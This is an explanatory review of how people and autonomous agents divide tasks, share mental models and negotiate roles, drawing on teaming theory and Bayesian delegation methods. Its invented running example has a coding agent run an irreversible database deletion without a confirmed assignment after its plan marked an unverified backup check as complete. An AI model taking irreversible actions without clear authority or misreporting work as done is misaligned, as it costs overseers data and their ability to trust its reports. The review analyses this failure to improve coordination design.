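# How people and autonomous agents share mental models and negotiate who does what

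## Dividing work between people and machines: the basic concepts

Function allocation is the division of a job's tasks between people and machines. For a long time, designers decided it once, before the equipment was in use. That is harder with agents, which are software systems or robots that choose and carry out actions with some independence from the people they work with. An agent can pick up a task that nobody gave it, or leave undone one that its human partner was counting on, so each needs some idea of what the other is doing and will do next. They may also have to change the division during the job, and an allocation that allows this is called dynamic. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of research on people working with intelligent machines, lists role allocation among the field's key challenges, along with explainability, which means helping people understand why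 a system acts as it does.

In an invented example, an engineer and a coding agent are preparing to delete a column from a company's customer database. Other programs may still read the column, and the only way to undo the deletion is to restore a backup. The agent has written the script, and either of them can run it. On Tuesday afternoon the engineer writes that they should get it done that night, but doesn't say who should do it. The agent runs the script at eleven, and three programs fail. When the engineer tries to restore the backup, she finds that the backup job has been failing since Sunday. Either of them could have checked it in a minute, but she assumed the agent had, because it did so before an earlier change. The agent's stored plan had marked the check as complete because her original request mentioned that backups run nightly.

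Both parties had the skill, and neither neglected a task it had accepted. *Models for responsibility assignment*, a work on systems made up of people and technology, calls this gap an unassigned responsibility, a critical task that belongs to no one. It is one of six "responsibility vulnerabilities", states of a system in which a duty can go undone and cause the larger operation to fail.

### From fixed lists to levels of automation

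Ten American psychologists planned a research programme for air traffic control in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Their report included a list comparing people with the machines of the day, and most later work on function allocation starts from that list.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
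| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
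| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Read literally, the list allocates each task according to the column it appears in, but its compilers warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. That warning has held up better than the list. A coding agent improvises around an unexpected error message and recalls the relevant passage from an enormous store of text, both abilities the list credits to people. But the list would not have helped with the database even if every entry still held. The engineer and the agent can both check a backup perfectly well, but neither knew who was doing it.

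In the same report, Fitts and colleagues argued that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity. Yet a person who must take over in an emergency needs an adequate picture of the traffic at that moment and just before it. From this they concluded that machines should, as a rule, monitor people. This reversed the usual idea, and the report's foreword predicted that readers would object. The researchers also sketched four possible control systems, from most to least automated. In the first, equipment does everything. In the second, people monitor automatic equipment. In the third, semi-automatic machinery does most of the work while people perform certain critical functions. In the fourth, people stay in control, with better displays and computers to help them.

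That sketch is a rough scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, developed a much finer one for the remote control of undersea vehicles, with ten levels of automation ranging from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. In the middle of the scale, the coding agent would propose the database change and run it once the engineer approved. A little higher, it would run the change unless she objected within a set time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that designers can choose a separate level for each kind of function: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An agent might read every server log without being asked but leave the engineer to decide whether to make the change. They also stressed that automation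 changes people's work rather than merely replacing it. Once the agent runs the database changes, the engineer has the new task of supervising it.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research with military teams in mind, describes a dispute over the scales. Critics say the levels lack scientific grounding, assume a fixed allocation and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the levels give a precise meaning to vague words like "semi-autonomous", let researchers relate automation to human workload and awareness, and can change over time. The defenders are right on the last point, since using one level doesn't prevent a later switch to another. But a level only describes how work is divided at a given moment. It doesn't show who chose that division or whether the other party noticed, and both mattered most in the database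 case.

### Three ways of changing the division

The machine can decide, the person can decide, or the two can negotiate.

In adaptive automation, the machine decides when to take over or return tasks, based on the situation or the operator's estimated state. The trigger may be a fixed interval, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological signal. The National Academies committee gives the example of the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes the controls of a fighter when a crash into terrain is imminent. It has saved several lives but may also make pilots complacent. The case for letting the machine decide is very strong here because the pilot has no time to discuss it.

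When the person decides when to change the division of work, researchers call the automation adaptable. The term is easily confused with adaptive automation, in which the system decides. A person who chooses when the change happens can prepare for it. But choosing adds work, and it is needed at the very moments when the person may be too busy to do it.

Negotiation is an exchange in which either party can propose, accept, refuse or amend who does a task. It needs mixed initiative, meaning that both the person and the agent can start an exchange or an action. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose treating the outcome as a kind of contract between the agent that performs a function and the agents that its performance would affect. Including the affected parties is useful because, in the database case, it would bring in whoever maintains the three programs that failed. The paper's evidence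 is slight, however. It comes from a simulation in which four software agents with different roles find their way through a maze, with no person taking part.

Writers on the subject often use "negotiation" for something weaker than the word implies. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, include role negotiation in their account of how people and robots work together, and they fault earlier reviews for overlooking real-time adaptation. But in the scheme they describe, the system works out who should lead and who should assist, based on how informative and reliable each side's signals are. Unless the person can reject the result, this is adaptive automation with better sensing. Under a set of NASA principles quoted by the National Academies committee, by contrast, the operator directs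 any change in who does what. The operator and the agent tell each other their goals and reasons, so the agent can argue for a different division of work, but it cannot refuse the operator's choice.

All three arrangements involve work that a list of tasks leaves out. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, distinguish taskwork, which the job itself requires, from teamwork, the extra work of coordinating whoever does it. Each way of dividing the taskwork creates its own teamwork, and each party must be able to handle its share of both together. If the agent runs the migration, someone must also tell it when to start, receive its reports and watch for problems. An engineer who could handle any one of those duties might not be able to handle them all on the same evening.

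### What each party knows about the other

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something behaves, used to explain and predict that behavior. The engineer's model of the agent included the belief that it checks backups before a risky change. An agent's mental model is the stored representation it uses for the same purpose, such as the plan in which the backup check was marked complete. Applying the term to an agent doesn't imply that it has or lacks a mind.

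Teammates have a shared mental model when their models of the task and of the team are compatible. The taskwork part covers equipment, procedures and likely mishaps, such as what the script deletes and how to restore a backup. The teamwork part covers roles, dependencies and the flow of information, including what each member can do and currently needs. Compatible models need not be identical. The National Academies committee defines the shared model by the degree of agreement between teammates, but it also expects members with different roles to know different things. Theories of joint work differ on how much the models must overlap.

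Agreement between mental models is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the database case, both parties believed the backup had been checked, and both were wrong. They disagreed only about who had checked it. If either had raised that question about teamwork, they would have discovered the taskwork error at once. The National Academies committee links team performance to the accuracy of shared models as well as their similarity. It also acknowledges that it is unclear whether models of teamwork among people, or between people and animals, suit teams that include AI.

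Baber and colleagues built a small example of how such models can differ. In their maze, a red square is a token to the agent whose role is to collect tokens and a trap to the leader. Both perceive the same square, but a message about it is useless or even harmful until the sender specifies what the square means for its own role.

A mental model lasts from one job to the next, whereas situation awareness concerns the present moment. Its three levels are perceiving what is happening (level 1), understanding it (level 2) and predicting what comes next (level 3), and researchers have methods for measuring each. Suppose the engineer had opened the backup page that evening. At level 1 she sees a job that finished in two seconds with a file size of zero. At level 2 she understands that no usable backup exists. At level 3 she foresees that if the change goes wrong tonight, nobody will be able to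 undo it. People can stop at any level. An engineer who glances at the word "finished" and closes the page, for example, stops at level 1.

Transparency means displaying an agent's state, reasons or predictions while it works. One way to provide it is an explanation, which is a message describing what the agent is doing or why. Other ways include a status light or a visible list of planned steps. Computer scientists often judge a system explainable if an expert can query it afterwards, but the National Academies committee says this is no substitute for the people working with the system understanding it at the time. A display also doesn't help someone who isn't looking at it.

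The need to see what a teammate is doing existed among people before computers could explain their reasoning. Fitts and colleagues found wide dissatisfaction with the new flight progress boards in American control centres. In most centres the assistant could not see what the controller was doing, and so could not help with important parts of the work and learned little on the job.

The National Academies committee adopts a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibrated trust refers to behavior, specifically relying on an agent only as much as its reliability on the task in question warrants. This requires judging the agent separately on each task. If the agent writes sound scripts nearly every time but its plans often mark unverified items as complete, a well-calibrated engineer accepts its scripts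 after a light review but opens the backup page herself to check its plans. An engineer who trusts the agent equally on both tasks will either check its scripts too much or check its plans too little.

The committee also proposes a measure related to calibration, the "over-promise rate", which is the fraction of relevant situations involving an AI system in which it falls short of expectations. A developer can lower that rate by improving the system or by getting people to expect less of it. For dividing tasks, an accurate expectation of a mediocre agent can be more useful than an inflated expectation of a good one.

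### Responsibility and authority

Task responsibility is the expectation that a given party will get a task done and answer for the result. Authority is the right and practical ability to act on a task or to change who does it. The same party often has both, which makes it easy to hand over one and forget to hand over the other.

*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) examines what happens when one party has authority for a task and another has responsibility for it. The paper uses authority in a narrow sense, to mean the requirement to execute a task, and responsibility to mean organisational, regulatory and legal accountability for it. In such a mismatch, the accountable party must find out how the task is going, monitor whoever performs it and perhaps intervene. A plan that lists only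 who executes each task leaves out this extra work.

To estimate how much monitoring different divisions of work would require, researchers simulated three aircraft descending towards Schiphol airport under one controller. They tested all 25 combinations of five ways of dividing authority between air and ground and five ways of dividing responsibility. Whenever one party performed an action and the other was accountable for it, the program added a monitoring action. Giving the flight crews more authority raised their load and lowered the controller's, as expected. Less obviously, the total demand on each party, including monitoring, depended more on who held responsibility than on who held authority. The simulated crews and controller acted instantly and without error, and the rule that every mismatch produces monitoring was an assumption. The study can therefore show how much monitoring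 a design implicitly requires, but not whether real people would do it.

If the engineer instead has responsibility without authority, her company holds her accountable for the database, but only the agent's account can open the backup store or halt a running change. She must monitor the work because she will answer for the outcome, but she can't do so if the agent displays nothing. If it displays the failed backup, she can see the disaster coming but can't stop it. Better transparency would improve her situation awareness without improving the division of work.

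A formal right to intervene does not solve this problem. Boardman and Butcher, whose work for a NATO group is summarised by the National Academies committee, list what a person needs for meaningful control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An engineer who has a working stop button but only four seconds to press it does not have enough time, and probably does not have sufficient understanding either.

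Software agents normally have the opposite mismatch, authority without responsibility. An agent can take on the duty of completing a task, but that is only part of the responsibility. A person remains legally and morally accountable for the task, even if no one has specified who.

### The five steps of a negotiation

A complete negotiation over a task has five steps. In the database case it might have gone like this.

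1. **Someone raises the assignment.** The agent sends a message that the change needs a verified backup and proposes that the engineer verify it.
2. **The other answers.** She accepts, refuses or amends. Say she amends: the agent is to verify the backup and she will run the script.
3. **The task passes.** This is the handover, the moment at which a task moves from one party to the other, by agreement or automatically. The agent now has the backup check, along with the access it needs.
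4. **Both register the change.** The agent's plan lists the check as its own and unfinished. The engineer knows that the agent has it, and that the script is now hers.
5. **Someone checks the result.** The engineer looks at the agent's evidence that the backup restores properly before she runs anything.

Real exchanges compress or skip some of these steps, and silence may pass for an answer. The collision avoidance system starts at the handover, without any proposal or reply. Under adaptable automation, the person raises the assignment and the agent has no authority to refuse it. The step of registering the change is easy to overlook because it can fail without a trace. The task has passed and the conversation looks finished, but one party is still working from the old division. Air traffic controllers had a remedy by 1951. Fitts and colleagues mention that controllers often asked pilots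 to verify that they had understood critical information, since it is hard to be sure that someone has noticed and remembered a fact.

That Tuesday, the engineer and the agent had barely begun to negotiate about running the script and had not negotiated about the backup at all.

### The chain of claims

Much of the case for agents that explain themselves rests on three linked claims: explanation improves the person's mental model of the agent, a better model improves trust and coordination, and these improve the division of tasks. Improving trust here means calibrating it, and coordination means managing the dependencies between one party's activities and the other's. The National Academies committee similarly judges that a team of people and AI will outperform either alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its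 input and exert timely control over it. Explanation can't meet all of these conditions, because it does not give people control over the system.

Each link can fail. An accurate explanation can arrive while the engineer is busy with something else. An explanation can also raise her trust by sounding competent without changing her mental model, so that she relies on the agent more but understands it no better. A researcher who measured only trust would count that as a success. Even if she knows that the agent skips backup checks, she may have no authority to reassign them.

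The division of work may also affect how well people understand the system. Fitts and colleagues thought that active work keeps people abreast of a situation and helps them learn, so an engineer who keeps more of the tasks may understand the system better for that reason alone. Finding good models and good divisions of work in the same teams is therefore little evidence of which produced the other. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary the explanation and then separately measure the person's model, the person's reliance and the resulting assignments.

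## What theories of teamwork say a person and an agent must share

Four theories describe what partners need to divide work well. Two came from research on people, one from attempts to define teamwork in formal logic, and one from robot design. Each would explain what went wrong in the database case differently: mistaken expectations, a failure to speak up, an exchange that stopped before anyone confirmed it, or software that gave the pair no way to support each other.

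### Shared mental models

Skilled teams often coordinate with very little talk. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1993 that they can do this because teammates hold similar mental models, which let them predict what the others will need and do. They described up to four models per person, covering the task, the equipment, particular teammates, and how the team interacts. Most later researchers merge the first two into a taskwork model and the last two into a teamwork model.

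According to theorists summarised by Lim and Klein (2006), similar mental models let teammates coordinate when they have little time or chance to talk. A team with good shared models therefore needs less explicit allocation of tasks, because each member can anticipate what the others will leave undone. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, add that teams use these lasting models to develop awareness of the current situation. With a shared model, either the engineer or the agent could have known to check the backup job, though not that it had been failing since Sunday.

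The engineer was doing what the theory describes. She predicted the agent's behavior from what it had done before, so she said nothing. This saves time when the prediction is right, but it leaves no message in which anyone could notice a wrong one.

Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000), in *The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance*, tested the theory on 56 pairs of undergraduates flying missions in a flight-combat simulation. They had each student compare concepts two at a time, then used a network algorithm to measure how closely the partners' answers matched. Pairs with more similar models of either the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. The quality of their teamwork statistically accounted for the whole link between similar models and effectiveness, as it should if shared models help by improving coordination. But the researchers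 measured similarity rather than creating it, so something else, such as general ability, could have produced both the similar models and the better performance.

Lim and Klein also found this pattern outside the laboratory, in a study of 71 military combat teams. How similar and how accurate members' mental models were both predicted how well the teams performed, according to a review by Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*.

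*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies of team cognition, a broader category that includes shared mental models. Team cognition had a correlation of .43 with behaviors such as planning and coordinating, and .38 with performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The latter corresponds to about 14 percent of the variation in performance. The link was weaker for objective scores (.31) than for people's ratings of the team (.44), perhaps partly because raters give higher marks to teams that seem to share an understanding.

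Their most useful result for dividing tasks is that transactive memory, in which members know different things and also know who knows what, correlated more strongly with teamwork behavior (.62) and performance (.44) than having similar or accurate knowledge did (.29 and .32). This suggests that an engineer and an agent would gain more from knowing accurately what the other knows than from learning all the same facts. I would not rely too heavily on the size of the gap, though.

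Only four of the 65 studies measured both kinds of knowledge, so the comparison is mostly between different teams doing different work. Some measures of transactive memory also included questions about how well the team coordinated, which makes them almost certain to correlate with coordination.

In a second meta-analysis, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), the same two researchers pooled 23 studies and found a weaker link with teamwork behavior, with an average correlation of .22. The correlation was .27 when team members judged how closely pairs of concepts were related, but close to zero (−.05) when they filled in ordinary rating scales. The link with performance was positive under every method. The rating-scale figure rests on only five studies, but it is a reason for caution about measuring a shared model by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements.

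### Joint commitment

Expectations don't oblige anyone to act. When two cars travel in convoy, one driver relies on the other, so they can't part without a word as they could if they just happened to be heading the same way. Cohen and Levesque (1991) tried to define this difference in their theory of joint intention. Partners are jointly committed to a goal when each wants to achieve it and all of them know this about one another. A member who privately concludes that the goal is already achieved, is impossible or no longer matters may stop working towards it, but must then make sure the others know.

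The rule exists because other people's plans depend on the commitment. If one partner drops a task without saying so, the other will keep acting as though someone were doing it.

The exit rule applies to finishing a task as well as to giving up on it. In the database case, the agent marked the backup check as complete, so the rule would have required it to tell the engineer it had done so, and ideally why. She would probably have seen the mistake at once.

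In Grosz and Kraus's (1996) account, a group can share a plan that is still incomplete, with gaps such as steps that nobody has worked out or taken on, and the members are committed to filling those gaps together. Each member also intends that the others' parts succeed, which is a reason to stay out of their way and sometimes to help. On this view, the backup check was a gap that both parties were already committed to filling, whichever of them did the work.

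Neither account settles who should get a task, but both imply that a division of tasks will break down if the parties can drop or finish tasks without telling each other. Following either account literally would require many messages, and an engineer who received a note about every change in the agent's plan would soon stop reading them. Andrews and colleagues nevertheless treat the commitment to inform as essential. They expect that a group without it will probably never form a shared mental model, or will quickly lose the one it has.

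### Common ground

Partners need to make sure they understand what they tell each other. Clark and Brennan (1991) used the term "grounding" for the work people do in conversation to establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. How much checking they need depends on that purpose. A nod is enough when two people are arranging lunch, but a nurse taking a morphine dose over the telephone reads the number back. The medium also affects how easy it is to check. A puzzled look across a table takes no effort, while in a chat window every check takes another typed message, so people are tempted to skip it.

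The engineer wrote that they should get the change done that night. On this theory, her message could not settle who would do it until the agent showed how it had interpreted "they". If the agent had replied that it would run the script at eleven, she would have had a chance to object.

Grounding can involve disagreement. Andrews and colleagues describe it as a cycle in which people state their view, check the other person's, clarify, accept or reject what they hear, and say what they have concluded. They cite research by Van den Bossche and colleagues in which teams that argued through their differences tended to develop more similar mental models. Simply building on each other's ideas was not linked to greater similarity. An agent that agrees with everything may therefore be a poor partner for developing shared mental models.

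Gary Klein and colleagues drew on this work in 2004 to set out what automation would need in order to be a "team player". They started from a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards a common goal and keep repairing common ground. The parties also have to be predictable to each other and open to direction. The ten challenges they listed for designers included making an agent's status and intentions obvious, having it pick up the same signals from people, letting it negotiate goals, and limiting the effort coordination takes. These are separate from the job itself, so a coding agent could write flawless scripts and still fail at most of them.

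### Coactive Design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that designers should ask how the parties' activities depend on each other, rather than treat task allocation as the central problem. Function allocation, adaptive automation and mixed initiative differ over who decides and when, but designers who use them still mainly ask which party should do the task. Johnson and colleagues borrow an example from Clark, in which a pianist may play the same notes alone and in a duet, but the duet requires a different process.

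Autonomy can mean being able to do a task without help or being free to do it without interference. An agent needs some of both, or it is a burden. It must also be able to give and receive help, so its abilities have to match what the person needs and can offer. If a person needs to know the agent's status, the agent must be able to report it. If she can help with a decision, the agent must be able to accept her guidance.

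In 2014 the group turned this idea into three requirements. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does. Designers can work out what these require by breaking a job into parts and listing, in an interdependence table, who could perform each part and who could support it. A small table for the backup check might look like this:

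| Part of the check | Performer | Possible support | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the latest backup | Agent | Engineer, if the files have moved | The agent displays the file's date and size | The engineer knows that the agent looks before every deletion | She can point it to another location |
| Restore it to a spare database | Agent | Engineer, who must grant access | The agent displays its progress and any access it lacks | The agent knows when she will be available | It can ask her for access, and she can stop the restore |
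| Judge whether the restored data is sound | Engineer | Agent, by comparing record counts | She sees the counts, and the agent sees her verdict | Both know that no verdict means no deletion | Either can ask the other to look again |

Now suppose the engineer takes over the restore because the agent can't get access. Nearly the whole row of the table changes, not just the name as in an ordinary task list, because the agent now has to know how far she has got and what she will do if the restore fails. The method's weakness is that it depends on the imagination of whoever fills in the table. A designer who never considered that a backup job might fail would leave out the row covering that failure.

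The four theories differ most clearly on what silence means. In shared mental model theory, a team that hardly talks may be an expert team, whereas under joint commitment and common ground, silence about who is doing what may mean the team is about to leave a task undone. Both can be true at different times, since partners who have confirmed their assumptions often enough can safely stop confirming them. But partners have less reason to stop if the agent's behavior changes with every software update.

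The theories also differ over how much the parties must share. Johnson and colleagues require team members to understand only where they depend on each other, not the whole activity. This fits the finding that teams work better when members know who knows what than when they have the same knowledge.

### Writing the shared model down as data

Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017) asked what an agent would have to store in order to keep its side of a shared mental model. Their framework has five groups of statements. They cover what each team member can do and tends to do; each member's current beliefs, goals, plans and workload; norms and obligations; types of activity and equipment; and the roles in the team. Rules then update the stored statements as things happen. One rule covers the acceptance of a task. Applied to the backup check, and with "∧" standing for "and", it reads:

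PROPOSES(engineer, agent, check) ∧ ACCEPTS(agent, engineer, check) → BELIEVES(engineer, GOAL(agent, check)) ∧ BELIEVES(agent, GOAL(agent, check))

Under this rule, if the engineer proposes that the agent do the check and the agent accepts, both then believe that the agent has the check as its goal. Acceptance is the step in the negotiation at which both register the change. The rule can be guaranteed for the agent, because accepting the task updates its records, but it is only an assumption about the engineer, who may have misread the reply or forgotten it by the evening.

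Under another rule, team members believe what their teammates tell them, which would not have stopped the agent from relying on the engineer's remark about nightly backups. A further rule requires an agent to adopt a plan proposed by a superior unless the plan works against a common goal, which leaves the agent only a little room to refuse.

The framework's main illustration is a hypothetical scenario. A biological contaminant has exposed 50,000 people at a football game, and a robot finds a victim who needs treatment it can't give. Without a shared model, the robot asks a human responder for help, discovers that it lacks the supplies, and contacts other robots one by one. With a shared model, it already knows which robot has the supplies. It also accounts for the responder's heavy protective clothing and the heat, so the robots arrange the delivery and tell the people the plan. This saves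 the responders effort, but most of the negotiating is between the robots.

Andrews and colleagues object that Scheutz and colleagues treat a shared model as something one agent can have by itself. A model is shared only if it matches someone else's, and the Scheutz framework has no step for comparing the agent's model of a person with what that person knows.

The review also found that the basic concepts were unsettled. Some researchers define sharing only as agreement between teammates, while others also consider whether the teammates are right. Many experimenters assumed that training or a common display had produced a shared model, without measuring it. Researchers also often ask about the current situation when they mean to measure lasting knowledge. As of 2022, the reviewers knew of no study that had measured the models of both the human and the artificial members of a team, and no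 version of the idea had been quantitatively linked to better performance in such teams. Experiments with mixed teams are needed to provide this evidence.

Measurement can also change what is being measured because, as Andrews and colleagues point out, a question directs people's attention to whatever it mentions. If a researcher had asked the engineer on Tuesday evening who had checked the backup, the question might have prompted a check that saved the database.

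### Does an agent have a model to share?

A sceptic can object that "mental model" is a term from psychology for something software doesn't have. Andrews and colleagues (2022) partly agree. They say that an AI system built for a specific task generally has nothing resembling a model of its team and makes no inferences about the people using it. That description fits today's coding agents less well, since they can read an engineer's messages and answer questions about what she wants. But an agent that answers well may not act on its answer. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that the reasoning a language model writes out does not always match its internal state.

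In 2010, Jonker and colleagues defined a shared mental model by the questions that two parties can answer about the task and the team, and by how far their answers agree. The definition doesn't depend on whether either party has a mind, so a database can qualify. This seems right for coordination, because the engineer needs to predict the agent whether or not it understands anything. But the test should include what the agent does as well as what it answers.

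People can form a shared mental model by adjusting their expectations to each other, but parts of an agent's behavior are fixed. For those parts, Andrews and colleagues note, there is a correct set of expectations for the person to learn.

Joint commitment carries over less well from people to agents. A person who silently drops a task lets someone down and can expect blame, which is a reason not to do it. A developer can build an agent that reliably tells its teammates before dropping a task, but if the agent fails to do so, blaming it won't help the developer.

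### Who answers for a teammate's work

That asymmetry leads to a more practical objection, that calling an agent a teammate misleads people about who is accountable for the work. Human colleagues can share the blame for a deleted column. But if the engineer tells her manager that she and the agent decided to go ahead, she implies that both are accountable, when only people can be.

The confusion can also hurt the person. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for an arrangement in which a human has little real control over the outcome but is there to take the liability. The human again has responsibility without authority, and calling the engineer the agent's teammate can disguise this.

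Defenders of the term can reply that it describes a way of coordinating and confers no legal or moral standing. This is an accurate account of the theories. Klein and colleagues wanted automation to be predictable and open to direction, and it can be both without anyone blaming it. But people respond to how an agent is presented. Andrews and colleagues cite work by Hanna and Richards in which an agent's humanlike avatar led users to expect humanlike behavior. That result concerns expectations, not blame, but it makes the worry more plausible.

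Calling an agent a "tool" can mislead people too. People don't expect a tool to object to a plan or start a job unasked, so an engineer who thinks of a coding agent as a tool may not look for its objections, and may not notice that it has taken on a task she thought was hers. It seems sensible to use the theories of teamwork when designing how people and agents coordinate, and to name the accountable person separately, whatever people call the agent.

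One theory is that the conflicts between a person and an agent also depend on whether the person sees the agent as a tool or a teammate. Someone who sees it as a tool treats a conflict as a malfunction, and corrects the agent, overrides it or stops using it. If the person sees it as a teammate, they can also disagree with it about the plan or about who should do what. If this is right, people who see the agent as a tool will have little reason to negotiate with it. They may also miss out on the kind of argument that was associated with more similar mental models in research by Van den Bossche and colleagues, though that research was on teams of people.

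### Proposals for passing on authority and accountability

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their framework for delegation between people and agents, in either direction, and between agents. They define delegation as splitting up a task, transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, and making roles and boundaries clear. They report no experiment testing the framework, so the ideas that follow are proposals for how delegation should work.

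They would begin with the nature of the task. A task that is easy to verify and undo needs little supervision, while an irreversible one, such as deleting a database (one of their examples), needs much stricter control. They also propose that nobody should delegate a task until there is a way to verify the result. If the result is too hard to check, the delegator should keep dividing the task until each piece can be checked. Under that rule, nobody could have delegated "get the change done tonight" as a task.

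Authority would be narrow and temporary. For high-stakes work, an agent would receive access only when needed and only until the task ended, sometimes with a person's approval. If it passed part of the work to another agent, it could pass on only the permissions that part required. The coding agent might let a helper read the backup store, but not delete anything in it.

Accountability would follow the chain of delegation. If the engineer delegates to one agent and that agent delegates to another, the first agent would answer to her for the whole job, even if the second agent was at fault. The first agent would have to check the second agent's work and give her signed evidence that it had done so. A permanent record would show who had delegated what to whom.

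Long chains would also contain "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. It is easy to picture the agent stopping before the deletion to ask the engineer whether to go on, but much less clear what it would mean for an agent to accept liability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a task could put down a deposit and forfeit it if the work fails. That might compensate the company for a lost database, but someone has to provide the money, and customers would still need an explanation of what happened to their data.

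Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question requests more often. People and agents tend to carry out a range of instructions without thinking, and some of those instructions can be ambiguous. When one is, the agent should challenge it or ask a person to confirm it. But people who receive too many requests for confirmation start approving them out of habit, so Tomašev and colleagues would reserve the interruptions for uncertain or critical steps. This requires an agent that can tell which steps those are. The agent in the database case had no doubts about the backup, so it would have had no reason to ask.

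## Computing who is doing what and when to speak

An agent that asks only about the steps it is uncertain of needs a way to measure its uncertainty. Researchers have built agents that do this by assigning a probability to every possible division of the tasks and updating those probabilities as they watch their partner work.

### Reading the division from a partner's actions

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a method of this kind called Bayesian Delegation. They tested it in small simulated kitchens modelled on the video game Overcooked, where software cooks chop, plate and deliver food but can't talk to each other.

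Suppose two cooks have two tasks, chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce. There are four possible allocations. The cooks can take one task each, in either of two ways, or both can work on the tomato, or both on the lettuce. Each agent starts with a probability for each allocation. It gives zero to any that includes a task nobody can start yet, and more weight to those the cooks could finish sooner. After every move it applies Bayes' rule:

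P(allocation | actions) ∝ P(allocation) × P(actions | allocation)

Here "∝" means "is proportional to", and the agent scales the results so they add up to 1. For the last term, it works out how useful each move would be to a cook who had a given task. A step towards the tomato is more likely from a cook who has the tomato task than from one who doesn't. The likelihood of a move is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the reward the cook can expect after making it and β is how rational the agent takes its partner to be. If β is zero, the agent treats the partner's moves as random and learns nothing from them. A very large β makes the agent rule out the true allocation after one clumsy step.

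The agent then picks the most probable allocation and does its own part. As evidence, it uses only what an onlooker could have seen, not its own intentions, so both cooks reason from the same history.

In nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs of these agents needed 35.3 steps on average, while pairs of greedy agents, each taking whatever task it could finish soonest, needed 71.1. Pairs that started with the same probabilities as these agents but never revised them needed 37.6. Pairs that revised their probabilities but started with every allocation equally likely needed 50.4. With two cooks, then, sensible starting assumptions saved more steps than watching the partner. Watching helped more with three cooks, who needed 34.5 steps with it and 41.3 without it. It also helped with a salad that the cooks could assemble in several orders, where agents that never revised their guesses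 often got stuck, each holding an item that the other needed.

This method would not have saved the database, because it divides up only outstanding tasks and the agent's plan listed the backup check as complete. The agent would not have assigned the check to anyone, however closely it watched the engineer.

### Counting words as evidence

Watching is also little use when the partner is out of sight. In November 2026, Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, extended Bayesian Delegation so that an agent could learn from what its partner tells it. The new formula has one more term:

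P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × P(actions | allocation) × P(words | allocation)

The agent uses a language model to compute the likelihood of the partner's words. Given an allocation, the model assigns a probability to each successive piece of the message, and the agent multiplies these together. "I'm chopping the lettuce" is far more probable from a partner who has been allocated the lettuce. Long messages are improbable under any allocation, but this doesn't affect the result because the agent compares the same message across allocations.

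Silence has a likelihood of 1 under every allocation, so the agent learns nothing from it. Theories of teamwork already disagree about what silence means, and this adds a third position.

The agent decides when to speak by calculating the entropy of its probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all the allocations are equally likely. With N possible allocations the maximum is ln N, and the agent speaks when

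−Σ P(allocation) ln P(allocation) ≥ ε ln N

where ε is a threshold between 0 and 1.

For example, a kitchen has two orders, a salad and a burger. The partner makes the salad under allocation A and the burger under allocation B. Both allocations are equally likely at first, and the threshold is 80 percent. Before the agent says anything, the partner steps towards the stove, a move with likelihood 0.3 under A and 0.6 under B. Multiplying these likelihoods by the starting probabilities gives 0.15 and 0.30, which become 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B when scaled to sum to 1.

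| Stage | P(A) | P(B) | Entropy, as a share of the maximum | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the partner's step | 0.33 | 0.67 | 92% | Speaks |
| After the partner's reply | 0.05 | 0.95 | 30% | Stays silent |

The agent says what it thinks the allocation is, and the partner replies. The language model gives the reply a likelihood of 0.05 under A and 0.45 under B, which raises the probability of B to 0.95. Entropy is now well below the threshold, so the agent starts on the salad without speaking again.

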